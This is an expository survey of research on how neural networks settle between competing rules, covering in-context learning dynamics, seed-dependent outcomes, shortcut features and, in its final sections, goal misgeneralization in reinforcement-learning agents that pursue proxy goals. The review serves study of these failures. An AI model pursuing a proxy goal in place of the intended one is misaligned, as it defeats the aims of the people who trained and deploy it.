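Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, explain the outcome by how fast each circuit learns. They gave a one-layer transformer a context of 100 items, each labelled +1 or −1, and asked for the label of one of them. In their simplified model, one circuit memorizes labels, another copies them from the context, and the network adds the two scores. The copying circuit needs a matching strength q, which focuses attention on the right item, and a copying weight w. Early in training,

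dq/dt = (c/C) × w × exp(q),

where C is the context length and c is the average probability that the memorizing circuit gives to the wrong label. The equation for w contains the same factor c/C. This is gradient starvation again, because memorizing labels lowers c and so slows the growth of copying.

The copying circuit forms only if twice the sum of c over all of training exceeds C × √(2π) × exp(−q₀), where q₀ is the initial matching strength. For C = 100 and q₀ near zero, this threshold is about 251 units of time. Suppose c starts at 0.5 and decays exponentially with time constant T, so twice its sum is T. If T is 200, the circuit never forms. If T is 300, it forms at about time 540, and if T is 1,000, at about time 290. If the circuit forms, it usually forms early, because little signal remains later.

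Nguyen and Reddy measured the sum in networks that could only memorize, and found that it grew as the number of items to the power 0.7. The theory then implies that the diversity threshold grows as the context length to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. The measured exponent in the original transformer was 1.41. This tests the theory more strictly than a fit to the same networks' outputs would, because the exponent 0.7 came from a separate experiment.

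In Nguyen and Reddy's model, copying fades only if weight decay acts more strongly on it than on memorizing. Once copying works, memorization slows greatly but continues. As the memorized scores grow, the copying weight lowers the loss less and less, until the reduction is smaller than the weight decay penalty. The 2023 results of Singh and colleagues only partly fit this account. In-context learning lasted longer when they applied weight decay to the layers thought to store memorized labels, as expected from the model. But it also faded in networks trained without any weight decay, which the model doesn't account for. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that the effects of weight decay on different circuits are hard to separate in more complex networks.

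### Circuits that share parts

Nguyen and Reddy treat the two circuits as nearly independent, but Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a task in which the circuits share a layer. Their two-layer transformer was given two labelled characters and had to label a third, which always matched one of them. It first copied labels from the context. Later it used memorized associations to choose between the two labels in the context, a hybrid of in-context and in-weights learning.

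The second layer hardly changed during this switch. In both strategies, it found the right label in the context and copied it to the output. But the first layer, which had at first linked each label to the character before it, later stopped doing so.

The rival solution shared a layer with copying, which helped the network learn to copy while the rival was partly formed, but the complete rival blocked copying. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training and no longer relied on copying. But training that began from a fully formed hybrid circuit never produced copying.

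Singh and colleagues also changed which solution had the lower loss. In their mathematical model, copying is faster to learn but has a fixed loss disadvantage, so it forms and then disappears. If the disadvantage is zero, it stays. In the original data, the matching characters were different drawings of the same character, which made an exact match harder. When they used the identical image for both, in-context learning persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network either. This is the most direct evidence that a loss advantage causes the late switch, though it doesn't establish how small an advantage would be enough.

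### Observations that separate the accounts

Gautam Reddy, a co-author of both the formula and the race account, later helped test where each applies. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had identified four strategies for this task. A network can count single states or pairs of neighbouring states, and it can use the counts to predict directly or to recognize a memorized chain.

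Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, networks briefly counted single states, then went straight to memorizing. With more, they first learned to generalize from pairs of states. Above about 7,000, they apparently never switched to memorizing.

Slowing the circuit that generalizes from pairs, without changing the architecture or the data, roughly doubled the lower threshold. This supports the race account, because the intervention changed neither the losses nor the complexities of the finished solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could match the shift only with refitted parameters. In another experiment, Gibson and colleagues told the network which chain it was seeing, and the threshold rose tenfold. That result distinguishes less well between the accounts, because the extra information makes memorizing both faster and simpler.

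One of Nguyen and Reddy's experiments also supports the race account. In their ordinary data, each context had a slight chance imbalance between +1 and −1 labels, which helped the copying circuit start to form. When they made the numbers of each label exactly equal, many more runs failed to learn copying and the diversity threshold rose sharply. A finished copying circuit works equally well on either kind of data, so comparing finished solutions would not predict this difference.

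Runs near a threshold give mixed evidence. The formula predicts a blend of the two predictors, while the race account predicts that each run learns one or the other. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 seeds near their threshold, and most either learned copying fairly early or never learned it. Gibson and colleagues saw a similar split at 94 chains. But Carroll and colleagues' regression networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two predictors, as the formula would suggest.

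The upper threshold seems to depend on what the network can represent. As the number of chains K approached 7,000, the delay between learning to generalize and the further drop in training loss from memorizing grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², so the delay is about 12 times as long at 6,000 chains as at 3,500. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that converts a recognized chain into predictions lowered the threshold tenfold.

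Researchers still disagree about whether transformers always memorize eventually. In a small version of Raventós and colleagues' network, runs with more than 1,024 tasks kept approaching ridge regression for two million steps. Carroll and colleagues' formula implies that such networks should eventually memorize, and they leave open whether their networks did not because of limited capacity, too little training or a difference between training and Bayesian inference. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing at high diversity, which they present as evidence against Raventós and colleagues' view. The figure of 7,000 chains doesn't settle the question, because it is extrapolated from shorter training times.

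## Near-ties decided by the random seed

If no training example distinguishes two rules, the loss gap between them is zero, so something else must determine which one a network learns. When researchers train the same network on the same data many times, changing only the random seed, they often find that some runs learn one rule, some learn the other, and some learn neither.

### Two multiplication tables that partly agree

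Wilson Wu and colleagues created such a tie with finite groups, which are finite sets of elements with a multiplication table that obeys a few rules. They took two groups of the same size, treated them as two multiplication tables for the same elements, and trained small networks only on the entries where the tables agree. A network that fits these entries could fill in the rest of the table according to either group.

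One pair of groups was S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and A5 × Z2, which combines the 60 even rearrangements with a two-way switch. Their multiplication tables agree on 7,920 of 14,400 entries. Out of 100 networks with different initial weights, about 4 learned S5, about 6 learned A5 × Z2, and the other 90 mostly just memorized the training entries.

Wu and colleagues then trained 10,000 smaller networks on a similar pair of 24-element groups, S4 and A4 × Z2. Of these networks, 6.5% learned S4, 0.5% learned A4 × Z2 and 93% learned neither, so S4 was favored by 13 to 1. If training chose solutions in proportion to their Bayesian probability, these odds would correspond to a free-energy difference of only 2.6 nats, summed over the whole training set.

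At the end of training, networks that had learned S4 tended to have a low loss, weight norm and local learning coefficient (the complexity measure in the free-energy formula). Networks that had learned A4 × Z2 tended to have a higher loss and learning coefficient, though both were still lower than was typical of networks that learned neither. S4, the more common solution, was therefore also the simpler one by these measures, and the two solutions' losses were only approximately tied in practice.

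The experiment can't show which measure matters, because the final loss was highly correlated with the learning coefficient and moderately correlated with the norm. The correlation with the learning coefficient surprised Wu and colleagues, since a lower loss usually goes with a higher coefficient within a single run. Many networks that learned neither group also had a low loss and a low coefficient, perhaps because they learned some other simple rule.

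They found no property of the groups themselves that always predicted which one a network would learn. For one pair of 96-element groups, networks only ever learned the group in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which seems to be the simpler of the two. For another pair, no network learned either group.

### When a run commits to a rule

These networks used all the training data at every step, so the initial weights determined everything that followed. It is more useful, though, to say that a run has committed to a rule once small disturbances no longer change the result. To find this point, Wu and colleagues saved the weights at regular intervals, added a little random noise to each saved copy and continued training. Runs committed some time after the start, but well before their answers on the remaining entries showed which group they would learn. One run drifted towards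 A5 × Z2 around epoch 600 and became more sensitive to noise for a while, then learned S5.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Butterfly Effect*, though they didn't look at particular rules. Early in training, even an extremely small change to the weights reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly.

A network can still lose a rule after learning it. Wu and colleagues trained networks on random entries from the whole S5 table, which consistently taught them S5, and then continued training on only the ambiguous entries. About 7% of the networks lost part of S5 while still getting every ambiguous entry right, and a few of these later relearned it. When the networks started with A5 × Z2 instead, 8% lost part of it. So not every set of weights that implements a rule is stable under training on ambiguous data, even though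 runs that reach the rule on such data are.

### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied a tie between two rules for strings of brackets. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket, so it rejects ")(", which the counting rule accepts. They left every string on which the rules disagree out of the training data and used 1,000 of these strings as a test. The score is the percentage of test strings a network rejects, so a network that counts scores 0% and one that checks nesting scores 100%.

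They trained 270 transformers with different depths, widths and strengths of weight decay. They ran each configuration 15 times, once for each combination of five sets of initial weights and three data orders. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind it had trained on, but scores on the left-out strings varied widely.

| Layers | Runs scoring exactly 0% (counting) | Runs scoring 90% or more (close to nesting) |
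|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| 2 | 0 of 90 | 15 of 90 |
| 3 | 5 of 90 | 13 of 90 |

Most of the deeper networks fell between the two rules, and only three of the 270 rejected every left-out string. Initial weights and data order mattered about equally. In many configurations, changing just one of them shifted the score by at least 10 percentage points, and the largest shift was more than 90 points.

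Weight decay made one- and three-layer networks more likely to count but two-layer networks more likely to check nesting. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one of the rules is simpler for every network.

Eighteen one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, classified the left-out strings by their first bracket alone. That rule would get half of the invalid training strings wrong, so the networks must have used something else on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket circuit is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on.

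They could often predict which rule a network had learned without testing it on the left-out strings. They checked whether it had an attention head that separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Among two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% scored above 50% on the left-out strings. But about a third of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head, so lacking one was weaker evidence of a low score.

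### Changing the odds without distinguishing examples

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet returned to the bracket task and changed which rule networks learned, using only strings that both rules classify alike. They tried to do this by making one solution more complex than the other. For each of 1,024 training strings, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the local learning coefficient in networks that counted and in networks that checked nesting.

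Wang and Murfet predicted that "almost nested" strings would make the nesting solution more complex, and that "almost equal" strings would make the counting solution more complex. Both kinds of string are invalid. An almost nested string would be valid without two extra closing brackets at the end. An almost equal string has two more brackets of one type than the other, and its running count of closing brackets is above that of opening brackets for at least as much of its length as it is below.

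They replaced 37% of the invalid training strings with almost nested ones in one dataset, and about two thirds with almost equal ones in another. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset and 100 on the original data.

| Training data | Measured change in complexity | Mean score on left-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31.0% |
| More almost nested strings | Nesting rose, counting stayed the same | 0.4% |
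| More almost equal strings | Both fell, nesting by more | 49.7% |

With more almost nested strings, complexity changed as predicted and all 100 networks learned to count. With more almost equal strings, scores moved in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason. The counting solution should have become more complex, but both solutions became simpler, and the nesting solution gained because its complexity fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that their theory, which describes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

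Learning speed might explain the results equally well. An almost nested string breaks the nesting rule only at its very end, so it does little to help a network learn to detect violations. An almost equal string usually breaks that rule in many places, while its bracket counts are nearly balanced. The new strings could therefore have changed how quickly networks learned each rule, and the experiment doesn't separate this from a change in complexity. Either way, the loss gap between the two perfect rules was zero in all three datasets, so it can't explain why average scores ranged from 0.4% to 49.7%.

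### Variation between language models

Networks trained on natural text can vary in the same way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

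On ordinary test examples, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs where the common shortcut of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first gives the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A follow-up, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), cites evidence that the copies that used grammar and those that used word overlap had ended up in separate low-loss regions.

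How much the seed matters depends on the training data, as Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) showed in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. Moving the first such verb gave the right answer on every training question, and so did moving the one in the main clause, as English grammar requires.

The networks also had to copy other statements, and these affected which rule they learned. Some of the statements had a clause embedded in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". None of the 50 seeds learned the grammatical rule when no copied statement had such a clause, but most did when all of them had one. With some mixtures, the runs that stabilized scored either 0% or 100% on questions that distinguished the rules. Other runs kept switching between the rules during training,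 even though their training loss was steady. Copying a statement requires neither rule, so these examples changed the odds of learning each rule without directly contradicting either one.

The result also depended on how many different sentence structures the copied statements had. With fewer than 5, the networks memorized. With 5 to 20, results were unstable, and with 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the grammatical rule.

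Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar splits in a model with 0.5 billion weights. They randomized its last attention layer and output layer, then continued training on mixtures of news and multiple-choice exam questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero because the models didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another that scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. A model three times the size consistently reached that level with only 10% exam questions.

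In smaller networks that learned addition, the most common result jumped as the networks grew, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an ability that appears suddenly in a series of single runs can reflect a gradual change in the odds of success.

Pretraining seeds can affect later training even when the pretraining losses are similar. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on facts about the relative positions of cities. They then trained each model on a new task involving angles, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but the models' best accuracy on groups that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss,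 only 2 were among the 15 that generalized best, about as many as expected by chance.

Yang and Park also trained two poor runs to match a good run's internal representations, which raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate the good run's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. The runs evidently differed in a way that affected later training but barely showed in their pretraining behaviour.

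Some of what language models do varies less with the seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and describes language modelling as largely stable, with some exceptions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that predictions from different seeds diverge early in training and then slowly become more alike in larger models, but not in smaller ones. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones. These findings fit with the earlier results if models trained from different seeds mostly agree on what the training data often tests and disagree mainly on what it rarely or never tests.

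### How many runs it takes

When runs fall into separate groups, their average can be misleading. If half the runs score 0% and the other half 100%, the mean of 50% describes none of them. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) gives a real example from models trained to detect made-up answers. Most runs of one training setup scored about 97%, but roughly one in five missed the required level, some of them scoring close to chance. Almost no run scored near the mean. Defining success in advance and reporting the share of runs that achieve it is more informative.

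A handful of runs can't establish that this share is high. If a fraction f of runs fails, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is

(1 − f)^n.

If each run has a 20% chance of failing, three runs will all succeed 51% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence takes 29 runs without a failure, because 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9^n is below 0.05.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
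|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

By this standard, many published success rates are rough. Chou and Hoang's 23 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 90%. In Wu and colleagues' first experiment, 4 networks learned one group and 6 learned the other, which doesn't show a preference for either. The split in their second experiment was about 650 to 50, which clearly shows a preference.

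Agreement among a few runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, reports two tasks where the estimated uncertainty was larger with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to agree.

Comparing two training methods takes even more runs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70% requires about 90 runs of each method. Differences in average scores can be just as hard to establish. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between seeds was about twice the 3.4-point margin of error for a 1,000-question test.

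The seed also has to vary across runs at every stage of training that could change the result. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models 14 times each, the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Thirty fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model could therefore agree closely even if runs from thirty models pretrained with different seeds might not.

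## How many distinguishing examples are enough

The experiments with ambiguous brackets and sentences changed which rule networks learned without adding a single example on which the rules disagreed. A more direct experiment adds such examples a few at a time and records when the network switches from the shortcut to the intended solution. In supervised learning, the share of distinguishing examples often gives the loss gap too. Suppose there are two equally common classes, the intended solution is always right, and the shortcut is wrong on a fraction e of each class. The gap is then

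−e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

nats per example. This is the formula behind the 0.056 nats for a background that is wrong on 1% of the images.

### Ten sentences in ten thousand

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran this experiment on RoBERTa, a language model with the same architecture as BERT. They pretrained 12 models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the published model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model to sort sentences into two classes. In every task, a grammatical feature and a surface feature both gave the right class. For example, every sentence in one class had a main verb ending in "ing" and contained the word "the".

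Warstadt and colleagues paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features to make 20 tasks, each with 10,000 training sentences. They replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of these with sentences in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the grammar. The test sentences also had disagreeing features but came from different templates, so recognizing a template didn't help. They also checked that each model could learn each feature on its own, and excluded the cases where it couldn't.

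Models with more pretraining needed fewer disagreeing sentences to switch from the surface rule to the grammatical rule. With a billion words of pretraining, the grammatical rule overtook the surface rule at between 0.1% and 0.3% disagreeing sentences, a loss gap of 0.008 to 0.020 nats. With 10 or 100 million words, it did so at between 0.3% and 1%, a gap of 0.020 to 0.056 nats. The models pretrained on a million words hadn't completed the switch even at 1%. The published model seemed to be partway through the switch at 0%, following the grammar in some runs and the surface feature in many others.

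These figures combine tasks with very different results. Most models ignored sentence length even without disagreeing sentences, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case. In the task that paired title case with irregular past-tense verbs, the published model learned the grammatical rule from ten disagreeing sentences. The models pretrained on 100 million and a billion words learned it robustly only with 100 disagreeing sentences.

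Training made five passes through the data in batches of 16, so the ten sentences appeared in at most 50 of the 3,125 steps. In the two-weight model of the bird and the background, learning a shortcut with 0.1% exceptions weakens the pull toward the intended feature 250-fold. The published model therefore probably never came to rely fully on title case, because pretraining had made the form of the verb nearly as easy to use.

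The description-length rule gives a rough estimate of how much pretraining helped. Over 10,000 sentences, the training loss gap adds up to 114 bits if 0.1% of the sentences distinguish the two features, 295 bits if 0.3% do and 808 bits if 1% do. If the rule applied here, a model pretrained on 10 or 100 million words would typically need 295 to 808 more bits to learn the grammatical feature than the surface feature. After a billion words, the difference would be 114 to 295 bits, and for the published model it would be close to zero. Learning speed could also have produced this pattern, since every run had the same number of steps.

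### How easily a model can extract each feature

Models pretrained on at least 100 million words could learn each of the four grammatical features in isolation, while those with less pretraining did poorly on two of them. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that pretraining mainly teaches a model which features matter. A simpler possibility is that pretraining keeps making the grammatical features easier to use even after the model can learn them perfectly in isolation.

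Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) call this ease of use extractability. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, they measured it by prequential coding, the method Marty and colleagues later used for coloured digits. Relative extractability is the shortcut's description length divided by the intended feature's, so a value above 1 means the intended feature is easier to learn.

Their exceptions were one-sided, meaning that the shortcut feature sometimes appeared without the intended one but never the reverse. If a share r of the examples are exceptions, the shortcut feature is present in (1 + r)/2 of all examples and gives the wrong answer in 2r/(1 + r) of those cases. When it is absent, the label is always negative and a calibrated shortcut has no loss. The gap is therefore somewhat smaller than with two-sided exceptions, at 0.007 nats when r is 0.1%, 0.049 at 1%, 0.26 at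 10% and 0.48 at 50%.

In the first experiment, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers, with 200,000 training examples. The shortcut was whether the sequence contained the number 2. When the intended feature was whether it contained a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network still made errors even when a large portion of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

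The measured description lengths were about 300 bits for detecting a 1 and nearly 400,000 bits for comparing the first and last numbers. Even with 50% exceptions, the perfect rule saves only about 138,000 bits over the whole training set, so the description-length rule would still favour the shortcut. But the 400,000-bit figure must be an overestimate, because listing the labels one by one would take only 200,000 bits. Lovering and colleagues attribute such overestimates to networks overfitting when they had seen little data.

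They then trained BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of features and starting from 2,000 examples per pair. For each pair they recorded the smallest share of exceptions at which the model scored above 0.99. This share tended to be smaller when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was the easier one, models could learn it with no exceptions and therefore no loss gap.

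BERT and T5 could learn each of the 20 intended features in isolation with more than 99% accuracy, yet the share of exceptions they needed varied widely. This supports the simpler reading of Warstadt and colleagues' results, because features that a model learns almost perfectly in isolation can still differ greatly in extractability. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, since they did not change a feature's extractability and check whether the required share changed with it.

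In a real dataset, 10% can be too little. Lovering and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues tested in 100 copies of BERT. The shortcut gave the wrong answer for 10% of the training pairs it applied to, but BERT still failed on test pairs that contradicted it. The loss gap is hard to estimate here because BERT's best achievable loss on the task isn't zero, and the shortcut applies to only some of the training pairs.

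Each study kept its training set size fixed, so neither separates the effect of the share of exceptions from the effect of their number. The distinction matters for larger datasets because some mechanisms depend on the share, while others, such as the margin comparison with 22 memorized exceptions, depend on the number.

### Question answering

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) seems to contradict Lovering and colleagues. Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of exceptions from 0% to 100% in sets of 4,000 or 5,000 questions, with five seeds, to find the share at which BERT scored equally well on exceptions and on questions that the shortcut could answer.

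The scores were equal at 70% exceptions for the shortcut of looking for the answer in the first sentence of the passage. In multiple-choice questions, they were equal at 80% for a shortcut based on a single word in the answer options, and at 90% for choosing the option with the most words in common with the passage and question. BERT learned the single-word shortcut more readily than the word-overlap one but needed a smaller share of exceptions for it, which is the opposite of what Lovering and colleagues would have predicted.

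The two criteria are different, though. Lovering and colleagues looked for almost perfect performance, while Shinoda and colleagues compared scores on two groups of questions that may not be equally hard. With four answer options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so word overlap doesn't help predict the answer when 75% of the questions are exceptions to the shortcut. If the two groups were equally hard, their scores should have been equal around that point. They became equal only at 90%, which suggests that questions with a high-overlap answer are easier anyway, and that by then training was teaching BERT to avoid such answers. With still more exceptions, scores fell on the questions that the shortcut could answer.

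For two other shortcuts, matching the wording of the question and matching the type of answer it asks for, BERT did better at almost every share on the questions that the shortcut could answer. These results therefore don't show how many exceptions a model needs to learn the intended solution. They can't be converted into loss gaps either, because BERT also makes errors on ordinary questions, and a rule such as "look in the first sentence" doesn't assign probabilities to answers.

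More recent designs use tasks closer to the way people use language models. In one task from *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the text includes an opinion about the solution. The opinion matches the correct label in 50% to 100% of examples, depending on the training set. At 95%, a model that uses only the opinion is wrong on 5% of the examples, and a perfect checker's loss is 0.20 nats lower. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares training data with 10% and 90% spurious examples, such as those where correct answers tend to contain a date. Comparing two shares this far apart can show whether the amount matters, but it can't locate the point where a model switches solutions.

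### When the gap is in expected reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase its expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a bias like the one Lovering and colleagues found. The gap is now the expected reward of the intended policy minus that of the shortcut policy, averaged over the training environments. If the shortcut policy fails in a share α of these environments and loses a reward of D each time, the gap is αD.

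Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily, so exceptions that make up 1% of the examples can produce a gap of 0.056 nats. Expected reward has no such penalty. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and 1% of environments distinguish the solutions, the gap is at most 0.01.

The agent must also come across the reward that it is missing. A classifier receives the correct label for every exception, however wrong its own answer was. An agent that always goes to the corner of a maze doesn't find out that there was a reward elsewhere. Suppose that in distinguishing environments the agent goes to the intended target with probability q = σ(z), where z is an adjustable score, and that only this target gives a reward of 1. These environments contribute αq to the expected reward, which rises with z at the rate

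αq(1 − q).

If the agent instead received labels and trained with cross-entropy, the loss would fall at the rate α(1 − q), which is 1/q times as fast. With α = 1% and q = 2%, the rate is about 0.0002 with reward and 0.0098 with labels, and only one episode in 5,000 contains the reward that favours the intended target. As q approaches zero, the rate with reward falls to zero, even though the rate with labels rises to its maximum. Training methods often include a bonus for random behaviour, which helps keep q above zero.

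### Goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, called a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022, including in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin is normally at the end of the level, so an agent can do equally well in training by just heading for the end. When they made 2% of the training levels distinguish between the two goals, the agent learned the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Langosco and colleagues tested no share between 0% and 2%.

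Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy can perform nearly optimally in training and still pursue the proxy goal. They scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a policy nearly optimal if its expected reward is within ε of the best possible. If the share α of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, some nearly optimal policy fully pursues the proxy goal after training. That policy's expected reward in deployment falls short of the best possible by more than βC, where β is the share of distinguishing levels there and C is a minimum loss that pursuing the proxy goal can cause in each of them.

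For example, if 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and training comes within 0.02 of the best reward, the agent may still have learned the proxy goal. With β = 0.95 and C = 0.5, it would lose more than 0.475 in deployment. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, so training may not find it.

By the same averaging argument, if a policy is within ε of the best reward in training, its average loss on the distinguishing levels is at most ε/α. To guarantee that this loss is at most 0.1 when α is 1%, training has to come within 0.001 of the best possible reward. When α is 0.01%, it has to come within 0.00001.

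The proposed remedy is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels. Regret on a level is the best possible reward there minus the policy's reward. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary will select those levels even if they are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the value of α. The proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and that the adversary can choose any level seen in deployment.

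### Cheese in a corner and cheese on a dish

They tested this with a simulated mouse in small mazes, setting the share of distinguishing levels to 0%, 100%, and values between 0.001% and 10%. In the first task, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal was to go to that corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a randomly placed dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Keys were usually scarce, but the distinguishing levels had far more keys than chests, so a mouse that pursued keys for their own sake wasted time collecting more than it needed.

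Ordinary training failed in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, but it already worked at 1% in the dish task. A level in the corner and dish tasks gives a reward of at most 1, so the gap is at most 0.1 in the corner task at 10% and at most 0.01 in the dish task at 1%. The gap in the key task is harder to estimate, because collecting extra keys mostly delays the rewards from the chests.

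The dish task may have given a different result because the mouse has to read a position from its input whichever goal it learns, whereas in the corner task it can ignore the cheese completely. Availability also mattered, since the input represented the dish in six separate channels and the cheese in only one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish a single channel as well, ordinary training became fairly robust even at small shares. This intervention changed availability while keeping the reward gap the same, which the language experiments did not do.

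Training for longer helped a little. In the dish task, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually overcame the failure as it continued past the usual 200 million steps. At smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most adversarial methods achieved within 200 million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran three seeds for these longer experiments. They note that one would expect this gradual improvement from the theorem if longer training reduces ε.

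All the adversarial methods worked in the corner task at 1%. The most powerful one, which modified existing levels and was given the best possible reward on each, worked in all three tasks even at 0.001%. But when it had to estimate that reward from the agent's attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the key task. The agent rarely earned a high reward on distinguishing levels by chance, so the method underestimated the agent's regret there. Ordinary training has the same problem, because an agent cannot learn from a reward it never encounters.

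### Policies that improve in stages

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), follows how policies change during training in a version of the corner task without inner walls. The cheese was at a random position in 40% to 70% of episodes and in the corner in the rest. Elliott and colleagues trained agents with 14 or 15 seeds for each of 12 settings.

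The policies typically improved in three stages. At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later, it still went to the top-left corner, but chose a route through the cheese if there was one. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Each of the first two stages lasted a long time, and the change to the next stage was fast. At each change, regret fell and the local learning coefficient rose. In 25 agents trained with the cheese at a random position in 60% of episodes, the coefficient averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages.

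In the second stage, the mouse can pick up the cheese on its way to the corner if the cheese is not below it or to its right, which is true for 29% of random placements. It misses the cheese in the other 71%. When 60% of episodes have random placements, the gap between the second and third stages is therefore about 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.43, before discounting delayed rewards. Even with a gap this large, agents could stay in the second stage for a long time. If training stopped there, the agent would usually ignore cheese that wasn't on its way to the corner.

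But agents went directly from the first stage to the third when rewards lost only 1% of their value per step of delay and the cheese was at a random position in at least 60% of episodes.

Elliott and colleagues extend the free-energy formula to policies, with regret in place of loss and episodes in place of examples. The learning coefficients of the second and third stages differ by about 203, so the formula would favor the more complex policy after about 20,000 episodes at a regret gap of 0.1 and about 250,000 at a gap of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents trained for at least 1.5 million episodes in the corner task, yet they pursued the proxy goal when 1% of the training examples were distinguishing. The comparison is rough because the mazes were different and the formula arbitrarily treats one unit of reward as one nat. Still, it suggests that complexity alone didn't prevent these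 agents from learning the intended goal.

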